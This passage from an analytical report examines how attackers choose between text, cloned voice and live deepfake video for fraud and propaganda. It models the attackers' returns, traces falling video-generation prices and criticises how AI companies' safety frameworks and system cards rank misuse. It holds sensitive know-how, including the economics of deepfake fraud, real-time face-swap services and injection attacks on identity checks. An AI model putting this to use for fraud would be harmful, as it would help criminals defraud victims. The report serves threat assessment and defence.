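A phone call leaves the target less time to check. The target can still hang up and call the relative or bank on a known number, which works however good the clone is, so the caller has to keep the target on the line. A voicemail in the same cloned voice gives the recipient time to replay it and ask other people about it. Fake calls are probably hard to verify because they happen live and in private, which is also true of video calls.

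Public video is usually easier to verify because many people can examine it. Strangers exposed the crude deepfake of President Zelensky within minutes, but nobody outside the Arup video call could warn the employee that his colleagues were fake. A private phone call is therefore harder to verify than a public clip, but there is no good evidence that it is harder to verify than a live video call.

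## Which features best predict the modality that attackers use?

Production cost and verification difficulty predict attackers' choice of modality better than distribution friction or emotional payload do, but each favours the modality used in only four of six well-known cases. Production cost is a poor guide when a single victim can lose a large sum. The channel that the target already trusts is often a better guide.

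### A simple model of the attacker's return

For an attacker who wants money, the expected net return from a campaign is

net return = N × p × V − (F + N × c).

Here N is the number of targets the attacker reaches, p is the share who pay, and V is the average gain from each person who pays. F is the fixed cost of preparing the campaign, and c is the extra cost of each target.

Production cost affects both F and c. Software and learning time add to F, while material that the attacker must make for each target adds to c. One clone of a president's voice can serve thousands of calls, but a fraudster who imitates grandchildren needs a new clone for every family. Distribution friction lowers N when a filter blocks messages, and raises c when the attacker has to pay for advertisements or telephone numbers.

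Verification difficulty raises p because fewer targets discover the fraud before they pay. It can also raise V, since a victim who finds out late is less likely to recover the money. Emotional payload also raises p, and may raise V if frightened or infatuated people send more. Because both features work mainly through p, we can't tell from a high success rate which of them caused it.

The model also applies loosely to people who want votes, attention or revenge, but nobody can put a reliable number on V for them.

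### Attacks that never come

A technique can work and still not be worth using. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) proposes that most internet users seem to come to no harm in a given year, although many follow insecure practices, because someone who attacks people en masse must make a profit on average. Knowing a dog's name may occasionally open a bank account, because some people use it as a password. But learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth, even though some of the accounts hold plenty of money.

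Many warnings about deepfakes overlooked this point. A demonstration that a fake video can fool people is evidence about p, but not about how many targets an attacker could reach, what each would cost, or how much each would pay.

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, calculates how well a profit-seeking attacker must be able to pick targets. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker must succeed in one attempt in 20 to profit, the attacker needs a visible sign that is 500 times more common among worthwhile targets than among everyone else (0.05 ÷ 0.0001). Signs that good are rare. By the figures Herley cites, even a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times more common among women with cancer than among women without it. Most people who would fall for an expensive attack are therefore safe, because the attacker can't find them cheaply enough to profit.

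Criminals also struggle to turn access into money. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves with stolen passwords recruit "money mules", people who receive a transfer and send the money on in a form that nobody can reverse. Each mule is useful only once or twice. In the model, V should therefore be the amount the criminals keep, which may be much less than the victim's account held.

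Herley calls an attack scalable if its cost grows much more slowly than the number of targets, as with mass phishing. He classed phishing that uses personal details as non-scalable because somebody had to research each target. Language models have since made that judgement out of date. In the 2024 phishing experiment, personalised emails that AI produced without human help got as many clicks as experts' emails.

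Phone conversations may be next. Google sells a model for live spoken dialogue at about half a cent per minute of listening and 1.8 cents per minute of speech, so a ten-minute conversation costs less than 25 cents. Legitimate customers pay that price for ordinary synthetic speech, and a criminal would have further costs, but it suggests that the need for human callers may not limit the number of calls for much longer.

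Face-swapping software lets attackers impersonate someone on a live video call, but the attack doesn't scale because a person still has to sit in front of the camera. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* explains that attackers with this constraint reach far fewer people than mass attackers do, so they need targets worth more than average. They also need that wealth to be visible and concentrated in a few hands. An employee who can move millions of dollars for a multinational company fits this description, which may be why the best-known video-call fraud targeted Arup rather than an individual.

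### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in the next table are invented. They show how a gang might compare three kinds of fraud and what could happen if live video became cheaper.

| Campaign | N | p | V | F | c | Expected takings | Total cost | Net return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 100,000 | 0.01% | $2,000 | $500 | $0.01 | $20,000 | $1,500 | $18,500 |
| Cloned voice | 2,000 | 0.2% | $9,000 | $500 | $0.50 | $36,000 | $1,500 | $34,500 |
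| Live video | 20 | 5% | $30,000 | $2,000 | $400 | $30,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Cheaper live video | 100 | 5% | $30,000 | $2,000 | $20 | $150,000 | $4,000 | $146,000 |

At first, the gang earns the most from the cloned voice. Live video succeeds 25 times as often and brings in more than three times as much from each victim, but the gang can make only 20 video calls. When the cost per video target falls to $20 and the number of targets rises to 100, video earns by far the most.

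Most of that increase comes from the extra targets. If the cost fell to $20 but the gang still made only 20 calls, it would earn $27,600, less than from cloned voices. If it made 100 calls at the old cost of $400, it would earn $108,000. Each video call already brought in $1,500 on average and cost $400, so the gang had good reason to make more. Something else must have stopped it, such as a shortage of skilled impostors or suitable victims, and cheaper software would help only if it removed that limit.

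The gang would also have chosen its 20 best targets first, so the next 80 would probably be less profitable. Video would remain more profitable than voice only if the average success rate across all 100 targets stayed above about 1.3%.

Live video is also riskier than voice or text. With 20 targets and a 5% success rate, there is a 36% chance that nobody pays and the gang loses $10,000. The chance that nobody pays is about 2% for the voice campaign and practically zero for text. A small gang that couldn't survive such a loss might therefore avoid live video even if video earned slightly more on average.

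### Comparing the features with the record

To test a feature on a real case, we need to compare the modality the attacker chose with one they could have used instead. In the next table, a feature is correct if it favours the chosen modality.

| Case | Modality used | Alternative | Production cost | Distribution friction | Verification difficulty | Emotional payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
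| Slovak election recording | Audio | Video | Correct | Cannot judge | Correct | Cannot judge |
| Biden robocall | Audio | Public video | Correct | Correct | Correct | Cannot judge |
| AI-related investment fraud | Text with fake video and voices | Text alone | Fails | Cannot judge | Cannot judge | Cannot judge |
| Arup video call | Live video | Email alone | Fails | Fails | Correct | Cannot judge |
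| Fabricated sexual images | Still images | Video | Correct | Cannot judge | Fails | Cannot judge |
| Political text operations | Text | Video | Correct | Cannot judge | Correct | Fails |

Production cost is a poor predictor of modality in the two cases with the largest losses per victim. The average AI-related investment fraud in the FBI's figures cost the victim $145,100, and Arup lost $25.6 million. When V is that large, even a fake that costs thousands of dollars hardly affects the attacker's return. Production cost is a better predictor in the other four cases. For example, the man behind the Biden robocall had little to gain from paying for video. People who wanted sexual pictures of an acquaintance could make still images from a single photograph before they could easily make videos.

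Verification difficulty correctly predicts audio for the Slovak recording because, in experiments with software from that time, people detected cloned voices less often than fake video with sound. The robocall reached voters privately, whereas thousands of strangers could have examined a public video. The Arup employee doubted a written request, and a video call then seemed to confirm it. The feature also correctly predicts text for political operations, because text contains the fewest clues that it is fake. That success is partly luck, though, because much of the propaganda in Taiwan wasn't false, so readers had nothing to check.

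The difficulty of verifying content does not explain why attackers use fake sexual images, because a victim's classmates can humiliate her with a picture they know is fake. Whether it explains the choice of modality in investment fraud is hard to judge. Victims often had weeks to investigate, which should have made checking easy, but the sham trading sites showed them profits that seemed to confirm the story.

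Distribution friction rarely distinguishes one modality from another, since a Telegram channel or a school group chat can carry a video as easily as an audio recording. The robocall is an exception, because about $500 bought 9,581 calls to chosen voters, or roughly five cents each, and no platform could take them down. In the Arup case, friction would have predicted the wrong modality, because sending another email would have been easier than getting an employee to join a video conference.

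Friction may matter more for how far a fake spreads. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call distribution the main bottleneck for propaganda, because AI makes false material easier to produce but doesn't make it easier to reach an audience. Daepp and colleagues reply that well-funded campaigns can get around this bottleneck by hiring influencers, paying content farms for posts or messaging voters directly. The evidence is mixed on whether text operations have an advantage. AI can vary the wording of posts to escape spam detection, but defenders find it harder to trace a video back to its source.

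Emotional payload has the worst record, mostly for lack of evidence. No large dataset records what victims felt when they paid, and the experiments on cloned voices didn't frighten anyone. A story can also frighten people in any modality. A text message threatening to kill someone's daughter may frighten a parent as much as a phone call would. The feature fails in the one case that allows a judgement, since propagandists mostly wrote text even though people find video slightly more persuasive than a transcript.

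### Did cheaper video lead to more misuse of video?

If cost kept attackers from using video, misuse of video should have grown after prices fell. The growth should have been largest among people with little to gain, since someone hoping to steal millions could have paid the old price.

Google's prices for AI video have fallen since 2025. On 17 July 2025, it began selling developers access to Veo 3, which generates video with sound, for $0.75 per second (Fortin, Martins and Odoom, *Build with Veo 3, now available in the Gemini API*, 2025). In September it cut the price to $0.40, The Decoder (2025) reported. On 31 March 2026 it introduced a cheaper model, Veo 3.1 Lite, starting at $0.05, according to Android Authority's *Google introduces a new video generation model as OpenAI shutters Sora app* (2026). In November, gen-ai.news' *Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash stretches AI video clips to 15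 seconds* (2026) reported that another Google model cost $0.07, 30% less than its previous version.

Chinese companies charged even less. *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, reported that Vidu Q4 Preview launched on 8 October 2026 at prices from 0.09 yuan per second. On 25 November another Chinese company released MAGI-2, which makes clips of up to 30 seconds with sound. It cost less than a sixth as much as Seedance 2.5, a leading competitor, according to *AI影片生成再掀價格戰！MAGI-2一次生成30秒 費用不到Seedance 2.5的六分之一* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報.

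| Date | Model | Lowest price per second | Cost of 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2025 | Veo 3 | $0.75 | $22.50 |
| September 2025 | Veo 3 | $0.40 | $12.00 |
| 31 March 2026 | Veo 3.1 Lite | $0.05 | $1.50 |
| 8 October 2026 | Vidu Q4 Preview | 0.09 yuan (just over $0.01) | About $0.40 |
| 5 November 2026 | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | $0.07 | $2.10 |

How far prices have fallen depends on which models one compares. Google's cheapest price fell by a factor of 15 in less than nine months, but that price is for Veo 3.1 Lite, a more basic product. The standard version of Veo 3.1 still cost $0.40 per second when Lite came out, according to the price table in The Decoder's *Google's Veo 3.1 Lite cuts video generation costs by more than half*. For people with suitable computers, the price of a good model has fallen to almost nothing. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026)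 reported in November that at least one model that anyone can download ranked among the top three for quality.

Video still costs more to generate than other modalities, but a criminal who hopes to steal thousands of dollars has little reason to care about an extra dollar or two per clip. At Google's list prices, 30 seconds of synthetic speech costs about 1.5 cents, a still image about 3.4 cents, and a short email less than a tenth of a cent. Even Google's cheapest video model costs about 100 times as much per second as its synthetic speech.

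Child sexual abuse material supports part of the cost explanation. Later cuts in commercial prices can't explain the surge in AI videos that the Internet Watch Foundation recorded in 2025, because it began in the first half of the year, before Google sold developers access to Veo 3. The foundation's analysts attributed the surge to freely downloadable models, so the important change was probably that people with little skill or money could make such videos at all.

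Campaign advertisements in the US midterms fit the timing better, since the number using AI rose rapidly after prices fell sharply in the spring of 2026. But the price cuts made little difference to campaign budgets. Sponsors had spent an average of about $620,000 promoting each of the 220 AI advertisements that researchers had found by October. Even at the July 2025 price, a campaign could have generated 100 versions of a 30-second advertisement for $2,250. Better quality, the approaching election and the savings from not hiring a film crew probably mattered more.

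A fraudster on a live video call needs to change his face and voice while he talks, so the price of a generated clip is the wrong measure for this kind of fraud. The cybersecurity company Kaspersky (2025) found criminals advertising real-time deepfakes from $50 for fake video and $30 for fake voice messages. It announced that deepfake services had become 400 times cheaper, but that figure appears to compare the new $50 minimum with the top of the range that Kaspersky (2023) had reported, $300 to $20,000 per minute of video. Comparing the two minimums gives a sixfold fall. That estimate is also uncertain, because the new prices may not be per minute and, as Kaspersky warns, many of the advertisements are probably scams aimed at other criminals.

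If the advertised prices are roughly right, fake video costs criminals less than twice as much as fake voice, so production cost would only weakly explain which one they choose. Lack of skill may be a bigger obstacle. beSpacific's *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World* describes a journalist's test of Haotian AI, a face-swapping program that has earned its creators more than $4 million. The program probably relies on free software, and its customers seem to pay mainly for technical support. In the model, such support reduces F for a gang that doesn't know how to set up the free version.

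Nobody can yet say whether cheaper face-swapping has increased losses from fake video calls, because the FBI's figures cover only one year and don't separate losses by modality. The Arup theft, which came before the price cuts, shows that high costs didn't deter criminals when the potential gain was large enough, but one case can't show how many other thefts those costs prevented.

The evidence for the cost explanation is strongest when a tool first becomes available to ordinary users. Ciancaglini and Sancho report in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* that some deepfake services are now free. Further price cuts matter less once a fake is cheap compared with the expected gain. In the invented example, cutting the cost of a video call from $20 to $1 would raise the net return by only about 1%.

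### Other explanations for attackers' choices

The basic model leaves out punishment. To include it, subtract q × L, where q is the attacker's chance of being caught and L is what the attacker would then lose. Steve Kramer spent about $650 on the Biden robocall and received a $6 million fine. If he had expected even a 1% chance of that fine, the expected penalty would have been $60,000, about 90 times what he spent.

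This term helps explain why, as Daepp and colleagues argue, sexual deepfakes and scam advertisements spread while covert political deepfakes remained scarce. Scammers already break the law, so using AI adds little to their legal risk. The makers of apps that fabricate nudes often operate where the law is unclear or unenforced.

Legal risk is less useful for predicting the modality. A consultant who fears a defamation suit has reason to avoid false articles as well as false videos. Members of online communities that make sexual deepfakes also fear prosecution, according to research that Daepp and colleagues cite. Campaigns openly published fabricated videos in the 2026 midterms, which is hard to explain if legal risk deters people from using video.

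Habit may also keep criminals using methods they know. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams predict that high fixed costs make mass attackers slow to exploit new software flaws. They also predict that these attackers will mostly use one flaw per version of a program and prefer flaws that are easy to exploit. Data from two million attack signatures supported these predictions.

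Apparent habit can therefore be a sensible response to F. In the invented example, a gang that has already set up its text operation would earn $19,000 from the next campaign, because it wouldn't have to pay the $500 again. Switching to live video at the original cost would raise its expected return by only $1,000 and risk a $10,000 loss. Similarly, Ciancaglini and Sancho expect few criminals to adopt malware that gets new code from a chatbot during an attack, because older methods are more reliable.

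Habit does not predict the modality in every case. Some people who made child abuse images switched to video within a year, and American campaigns adopted AI video within one election cycle. In both cases the new tools were easy to use, so switching required little new investment. This suggests that habit delays the spread of difficult tools more than easy ones, which would make its effect hard to separate from that of production cost.

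The channel that the target already trusts predicts modality better. Many banks and cryptocurrency exchanges ask new customers to show their faces to a camera, so a criminal who wants to open an account in someone else's name needs a moving face. An email or a cloned voice would be cheaper, but neither would pass the check. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) predicts that attackers will use better face swaps against these checks, and more "injection attacks", in which software feeds fake footage to the check in place of the camera's picture.

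In online romance, too, someone who has exchanged messages with a stranger for weeks may want to see them on video before trusting them. 404 Media's *The Age of Realtime Deepfake Fraud Is Here* describes a fraudster using a face swap to flirt with an elderly woman over Skype. *Beware of “Face-swapping” Online Friends*, a warning from the Hong Kong investor-education body IFEC, says that scammers may alter their appearance during video calls to win victims' trust before proposing an investment. Fake video is useful in these frauds because refusing a call would make the target suspicious.

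The same idea fits most of the six cases. A Hong Kong employee of a British company would expect to have some meetings with head office by video. Campaigns often phone voters before an election, and people who leak secret conversations often leak audio. The idea also helps explain why content farms in Taiwan moved from text to video, since much of their audience had moved to short-video platforms.

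Channel fit can become true by definition. Anyone who telephones a target has to use sound, so saying that phone scammers use audio explains nothing. Channel fit predicts modality only if one can identify the target's trusted channel before learning what the attacker did. It also doesn't explain why an attacker chose that channel over another that the target trusted just as much.

Demand for the message is the remaining explanation. If people accept falsehoods that fit their views, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue, we would expect easily made text and cheapfakes in politics, which is mostly what fact-checkers found. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they note that the argument may apply best to close, polarised elections in which both parties can already reach voters. They also exclude financial scams, where they think more sophisticated video could be more convincing.

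Demand explains why sexual deepfakes use images rather than text, because text is a poor substitute for a sexual picture of a particular person. But demand doesn't explain why still images became widespread among private individuals before video did, and production cost is a better explanation for that.

Even in fraud, better fakes don't always help. Daepp and colleagues suggest that an obviously fake advertisement may benefit a scammer because sceptical people ignore it and only the most gullible respond. This filtering is useful when the first contact takes little effort but the later conversation takes hours. A more realistic advertisement might attract more replies, but also more people who ask difficult questions and never pay. In the model, replies would increase, but p would fall among the people who take up the most of the gang's time. If AI agents take over those conversations, sceptics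 will take up less of that time, and this advantage of crude fakes should shrink.

### The danger of explaining cases afterwards

Features that fit six known cases are easy to find. A feature with a 50% chance of being correct each time would get at least four of the six right about a third of the time. Among four such features, there would be an 81% chance that at least one did so. The track records of production cost and verification difficulty are therefore weak evidence that either would predict new cases.

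The results also depend on which alternative each attack is compared with. The table compares the Biden robocall with a public video because that is what forecasters feared, but Kramer could also have sent the same voters a text message. With text as the alternative, production cost would predict the wrong modality, since text is cheaper than a cloned voice, and distribution friction would barely distinguish between the two. An analyst who wanted either feature to predict well could choose a comparison that favors it, perhaps without noticing.

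Famous cases are also a poor sample. They include attacks that succeeded or attracted attention, but few failed attempts and no attacks that criminals considered and rejected. Florêncio and Herley's argument is mainly about attacks that nobody carries out because they aren't profitable. A good test would therefore include modalities that attackers could have used but didn't, along with attempts that companies stopped.

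Researchers could avoid much of this hindsight by publishing predictions before they collect the cases. They would need to say what counts as a case, which alternative they will compare it with, and what result would count against each explanation. Live video is a good subject for such predictions, because software that can hold a convincing video call without a human operator would remove the labour that now limits the number of calls.

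If production cost is the main constraint, the number of fake video calls should then rise and the average loss should fall, as gangs start targeting less wealthy people. If channel fit matters more, most of the growth should come from identity checks, online dating, job interviews and company meetings, with little change in scams that already work by text or phone. If habit matters, new gangs should adopt the software before established ones do. If legal risk matters most, anonymous and foreign attackers should account for nearly all of the increase, and the increase should slow where police start making arrests.

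## How should AI evaluations rank misuse threats?

Evaluators should rank most misuse threats by how much harm a model would add to what attackers can already do. Biological attacks and other catastrophes need a separate list because too few have happened to estimate the added harm from past cases. The leading AI companies have formal thresholds for some catastrophes but none specifically for impersonation or fraud, which they handle mainly through product rules.

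### What a misuse evaluation measures

AI evaluations include several kinds of test. In a capability test, evaluators measure what a model could do for an attacker who had got past its safeguards. In a safeguard test, they ask the finished product for forbidden material and count how often they get it. In an uplift study, they give one group of people the model and another group only existing tools, then compare how well each group carries out a harmless version of an attack.

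A test of realism measures only capability. Suppose viewers mistake 40% of an old video model's clips for real footage and 60% of a new model's. A bank could not tell from this how many more customers will lose money, because the test doesn't measure how many frauds criminals attempt with video or how many victims would have believed a cruder fake. A school would learn even less, because fabricated nudes do harm even when nobody believes they are real. Daepp and colleagues likewise think the main risk from AI propaganda is greater efficiency, not photorealism, and want defences that work at the same scale.

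Evaluators need to rank threats because safeguards are expensive. OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A company that uses this much computing power on one threat has less for others.

### What the companies' safety frameworks cover

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous abilities the company looks for in its most advanced models and the safeguards they require.

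OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers two areas of misuse (biological and chemical weapons, and cyberattacks), along with AI that speeds up AI research. A risk must meet five criteria to be included. There must be a plausible route from the AI system to the harm, and evaluators must be able to measure the abilities involved. The harm must be severe, which for OpenAI means that it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It must be "net new", meaning the same attackers could not cause it at that scale or cost with older tools, such as those of 2021. Finally, people must feel the harm immediately or have no feasible way to remedy it.

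Fraud does not meet these criteria. Victims reported $893 million in AI-related losses to the FBI for 2025, and that total would have to be more than 100 times larger to reach even $100 billion. INTERPOL's estimate of $442 billion for fraud worldwide is large enough, but it includes fraud committed without AI, which is not net new.

OpenAI also tracked persuasion until April 2025. It said it stopped because persuasion did not fit the criteria and many of the problems needed solutions across society. It said it would rely instead on its rules against using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and on investigations of misuse. The 2024 elections give this decision some support, since covert political deepfakes were scarce and had little known effect. But the last criterion can exclude harms that build up slowly, however large they become, and chatbots have since proved more persuasive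 than elite debaters. With a threshold, OpenAI would have had to decide in advance how persuasive a model could become before it needed stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, brought back a form of the category. It lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over AI. It sets capability tiers for the other three but not for manipulation, because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may deal with such risks better than testing before release. Monitoring can catch tactics that no tester imagined, but OpenAI can monitor only its own services.

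This second document also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The Arup theft would still have had to be about 40 times as large to reach it.

While OpenAI was dropping persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation that September, and Google kept it in the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A model reaches the threshold if its interactions with people can systematically and substantially change their beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and so add to expected harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory. It sees little reason for very costly security against theft of such a model, because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

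The threshold could cover a chatbot that talks thousands of pensioners into sham investments. But it would not obviously cover a fake celebrity video that a criminal makes with Google's software and posts as an ad, because the victims never interact with the model. So testing a model for manipulation is a poor way to test it for impersonation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and for automated research. The company addresses other concerns through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

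| Company | Misuse thresholds | Persuasion or manipulation | Baseline for judging what AI adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | Dropped in 2025; listed again later, without capability tiers | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation | Exploratory threshold | A world without generative AI |
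| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons | No threshold | For novel weapons, the best AI models of 2023 |

These lists are a poor guide to misuse in general. The companies designed the frameworks for catastrophes, so the lists leave out threats such as fabricated sexual images, which have already harmed many people.

### How companies test voice and video models

Companies publish their tests of individual models in documents called system cards. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes a model that generated video with matching sound. OpenAI collected thousands of prompts from testers who tried to get forbidden material, and ran them through a version of the model that did not refuse requests. It then measured how much of the unsafe material its filters blocked and how much harmless material they let through.

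| Category | Unsafe material blocked | Harmless material allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Adult sexual content without a real person's likeness | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Adult sexual content with a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 97.0% |
| Political persuasion that broke the rules | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 99.1% |

None of the six categories is impersonation or fraud, although OpenAI's rules banned both. The company relied mostly on restricting whom users could depict. At launch, users could not generate public figures from a written description, and they could show other real people only if those people had agreed through a dedicated feature. OpenAI explained that some deceptive content depends heavily on context, which makes it hard for software to detect. For example, a video of a man asking his mother for money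 could be a family joke or part of a scam.

High blocking rates can also give false reassurance. The filters missed about 4.5% of the forbidden political material. If each attempt independently had that chance of getting through, someone who tried 16 times would be more likely than not to succeed at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI could ban a persistent user, so the number of attempts needed may be quite different.

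Blocking rates also don't measure what Sora added to the tools people already had. Researchers got a chance to measure this when OpenAI withdrew the product on 26 April 2026, according to its *Creating with Sora safely*. The number of new fakes should have fallen for a while if Sora had been important to people who made deceptive videos, but hardly changed if they moved to other generators.

OpenAI has tested its voice models for some abilities that matter for impersonation. The risks in its *GPT-4o System Card* include unauthorised voice generation, in which a model speaks in a voice it is not supposed to use, and speaker identification, in which it recognises who is talking. But a model that never copied anyone's voice could still help a fraudster pose as a bank employee, since the fraudster would mainly need it to hold a natural conversation. The models in OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card*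 (2026) can listen and respond continuously, so they can follow pauses and interruptions. A useful fraud test for such a model would include calls in a voice the listener doesn't know.

Google DeepMind has come closer to measuring effects on people. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Researchers randomly assigned participants to a model explicitly told to manipulate them, a model without such instructions, or a comparison group without AI. They measured participants' attitudes before and after, then observed their behavior, for example in simulated investment decisions. They also counted how often the model used manipulative tactics.

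The model was least effective at manipulating people about health, and success in one domain did not predict success in another. A single persuasiveness score would therefore be a bad way to rank threats. The investment scenarios are especially relevant to fraud because people lose so much money to sham investments. The team plans to study audio, video and images next, which would help show whether a fake face or voice makes a conversation more manipulative.

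### Ranking threats by added harm

Evaluators could rank frequent kinds of misuse in five steps.

1. Write out the attack chain, from choosing a target to the final harm.
2. Find the step that limits attackers now.
3. Measure how far the model makes that step cheaper or more successful than existing tools do.
4. Multiply the increase in success by the number of attempts and the harm from each success.
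5. Name the events, such as a fall in price, that will require a new ranking.

In a hypothetical fraud, criminals pose as a company's finance chief in a video meeting. Half of the employees they contact reply, 80% of those join the meeting, and a quarter of those who join send money. The fraud succeeds with 10% of the employees contacted (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25). If every employee replied, the success rate would double to 20%. If everyone who replied joined the meeting, it would rise only to 12.5%. If everyone who joined sent money, it would rise to 40%, so the meeting is the limiting step. If a new model lets the criminals get money from three-quarters of the employees who join, the success rate rises to 30%.

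The next table compares this fraud with an invented text scam that the same model makes slightly more effective.

| | Text scam | Fake meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts each year | 10,000 | 50 |
| Success rate with existing tools | 1% | 10% |
| Success rate with the new model | 1.5% | 30% |
| Loss per success | $5,000 | $200,000 |
| Extra successes | 50 | 10 |
| Added harm | $250,000 | $2 million |

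With the new model, the text scam has 150 victims a year and the fake meeting has 15. Ranking them by frequency would put the text scam first, but the new model adds eight times as much harm through the fake meeting. This calculation uses victims' losses, whereas the model of the attacker's return uses what criminals keep.

The table also holds the number of attempts constant, but criminals may attempt many more text scams if the new model writes the messages and handles the replies. At the higher success rate, the text scam would add more harm than the fake meeting once attempts passed about 33,000 a year. Evaluators who test only whether AI messages are more convincing would miss the harm from extra attempts, so they also need to measure how much labour the model saves.

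Experiments can measure the success rates, but small improvements are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5%, researchers would need about 7,700 people in each group. Testing the fake meeting would take far fewer people, but a small trial would leave its rank uncertain. If 3 of 30 people fell for the old fake and 9 of 30 fell for the new one, the 95% confidence interval for the added harm would run from almost nothing to almost $4 million, so the true figure could be below the text scam's $250,000.

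The number of attempts is usually harder to estimate than the success rate, because records of misuse have the reporting biases that affect every incident database. Evaluators should therefore try a range of values for the number of attempts and check whether the ranking changes. They also need a separate ranking for sexual abuse, based on the number of victims and how badly it affects them, since any monetary value they assigned to a fabricated nude of a schoolgirl would be arbitrary.

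### Which existing tools should evaluators compare with?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all measure what AI adds against a baseline from the past. This is a good way to measure the total danger AI has added, but a poor way to measure what a single new release adds. A voice model released in 2026 may make fraud much easier than it was in 2021, but no easier than it already is with the cloning services criminals can buy.

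Comparing each model only with its competitors has the opposite fault. If ten successive releases each increased an attack's success rate by a tenth, each increase might look negligible, but together they would multiply the rate by 2.6. Evaluators could avoid both problems by publishing two figures, one comparing the model with the tools available in a fixed year and the other with the best tools available at its release.

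Google already makes something like the second comparison when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. It considers whether other public models have the same abilities and weaker safeguards, because its own release is then less likely to add much risk. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, but it would have to announce the change, conclude that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the competitor.

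### When should they rank the threats again?

A ranking can quickly go out of date when prices fall as steeply as they recently did for AI video. Evaluators should also reconsider the order when someone releases a powerful model that anyone can download, or when software can hold a convincing video call without a human operator. Better defences can change the order too. If banks began to delay large transfers to new accounts, fake meetings would probably do less damage.

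Some important changes in misuse risk have little to do with a model's abilities. An evaluator who compared Grok's sexualised pictures with those from existing apps might have found no uplift. The danger came largely from X's decision to put the feature inside a social network.

OpenAI's framework calls for new tests if significant new features make an old assessment obsolete, so a change like this could require them. Google's framework requires another full assessment for a new version of a released model if it is materially more capable and that could undermine the case for accepting its risks. That rule might not cover a new feature, although Google also updates its risk assessments based on monitoring after release.

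### What software flaws show about counting

Ranking threats by how much dangerous material exists can mislead, as computer security shows. By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to the French technology site Clubic. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. But the share of flaws that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

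An analyst needs both the total number of flaws and the steady share exploited to see that attackers use few of the flaws but can still exploit more of them as the total grows. At 1.4%, they would exploit about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 if the same share applied in 2025. This increase doesn't measure harm, since attackers might use one flaw against thousands of companies and another against a single target. They have also had less time to exploit the most recently found flaws.

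Counts of AI-generated videos have similar weaknesses. A tenfold rise in fake clips might add no fraud if criminals were short of people to run the scams, but a lot if they were short of clips.

The low share of exploited flaws may not last, because AI is also getting better at exploiting them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's critical threshold for cyberattacks. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Constantin reported that OpenAI had already begun to rewrite its Preparedness Framework in August, when the model was approaching that threshold. If such models remove the step that has limited attackers, the exploited share should rise, and evaluators should treat that rise as a reason to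 re-rank cyberattacks.

### Can past incidents rank catastrophes?

A ranking based on attempts and losses can badly underrate biological attacks. Very few people have attempted one, and the first success with AI's help might kill more people than all earlier misuse of AI combined. If evaluators wait for incidents to justify a high rank, they will act too late. OpenAI says in a footnote to its framework that significant safeguards may be necessary against "harms that have never been realized".

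A long period without an attack is weak evidence of safety. Suppose an attack that would kill a million people has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, but there is an 82% chance that 20 years will pass without an attack. With 95% confidence, 20 years without an attack would rule out only annual chances above about 14%. That calculation also assumes that the chance stays constant, and the concern is that new models will increase it.

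The objection is correct, so evaluators need another source for their estimates of catastrophes. Expert judgement is the obvious alternative, but a frightening imagined scene can inflate estimates of harm from biological attacks just as it can for fake videos.

Writing out the attack chain gives some protection against this. OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat into ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release, and tests how much sensitive information its models can provide at each stage. If attackers mostly fail because they lack laboratory skill, a model that answers every written question correctly may add little danger. Treating its score on those questions as a measure of risk would repeat the mistake of judging deepfakes by their realism.

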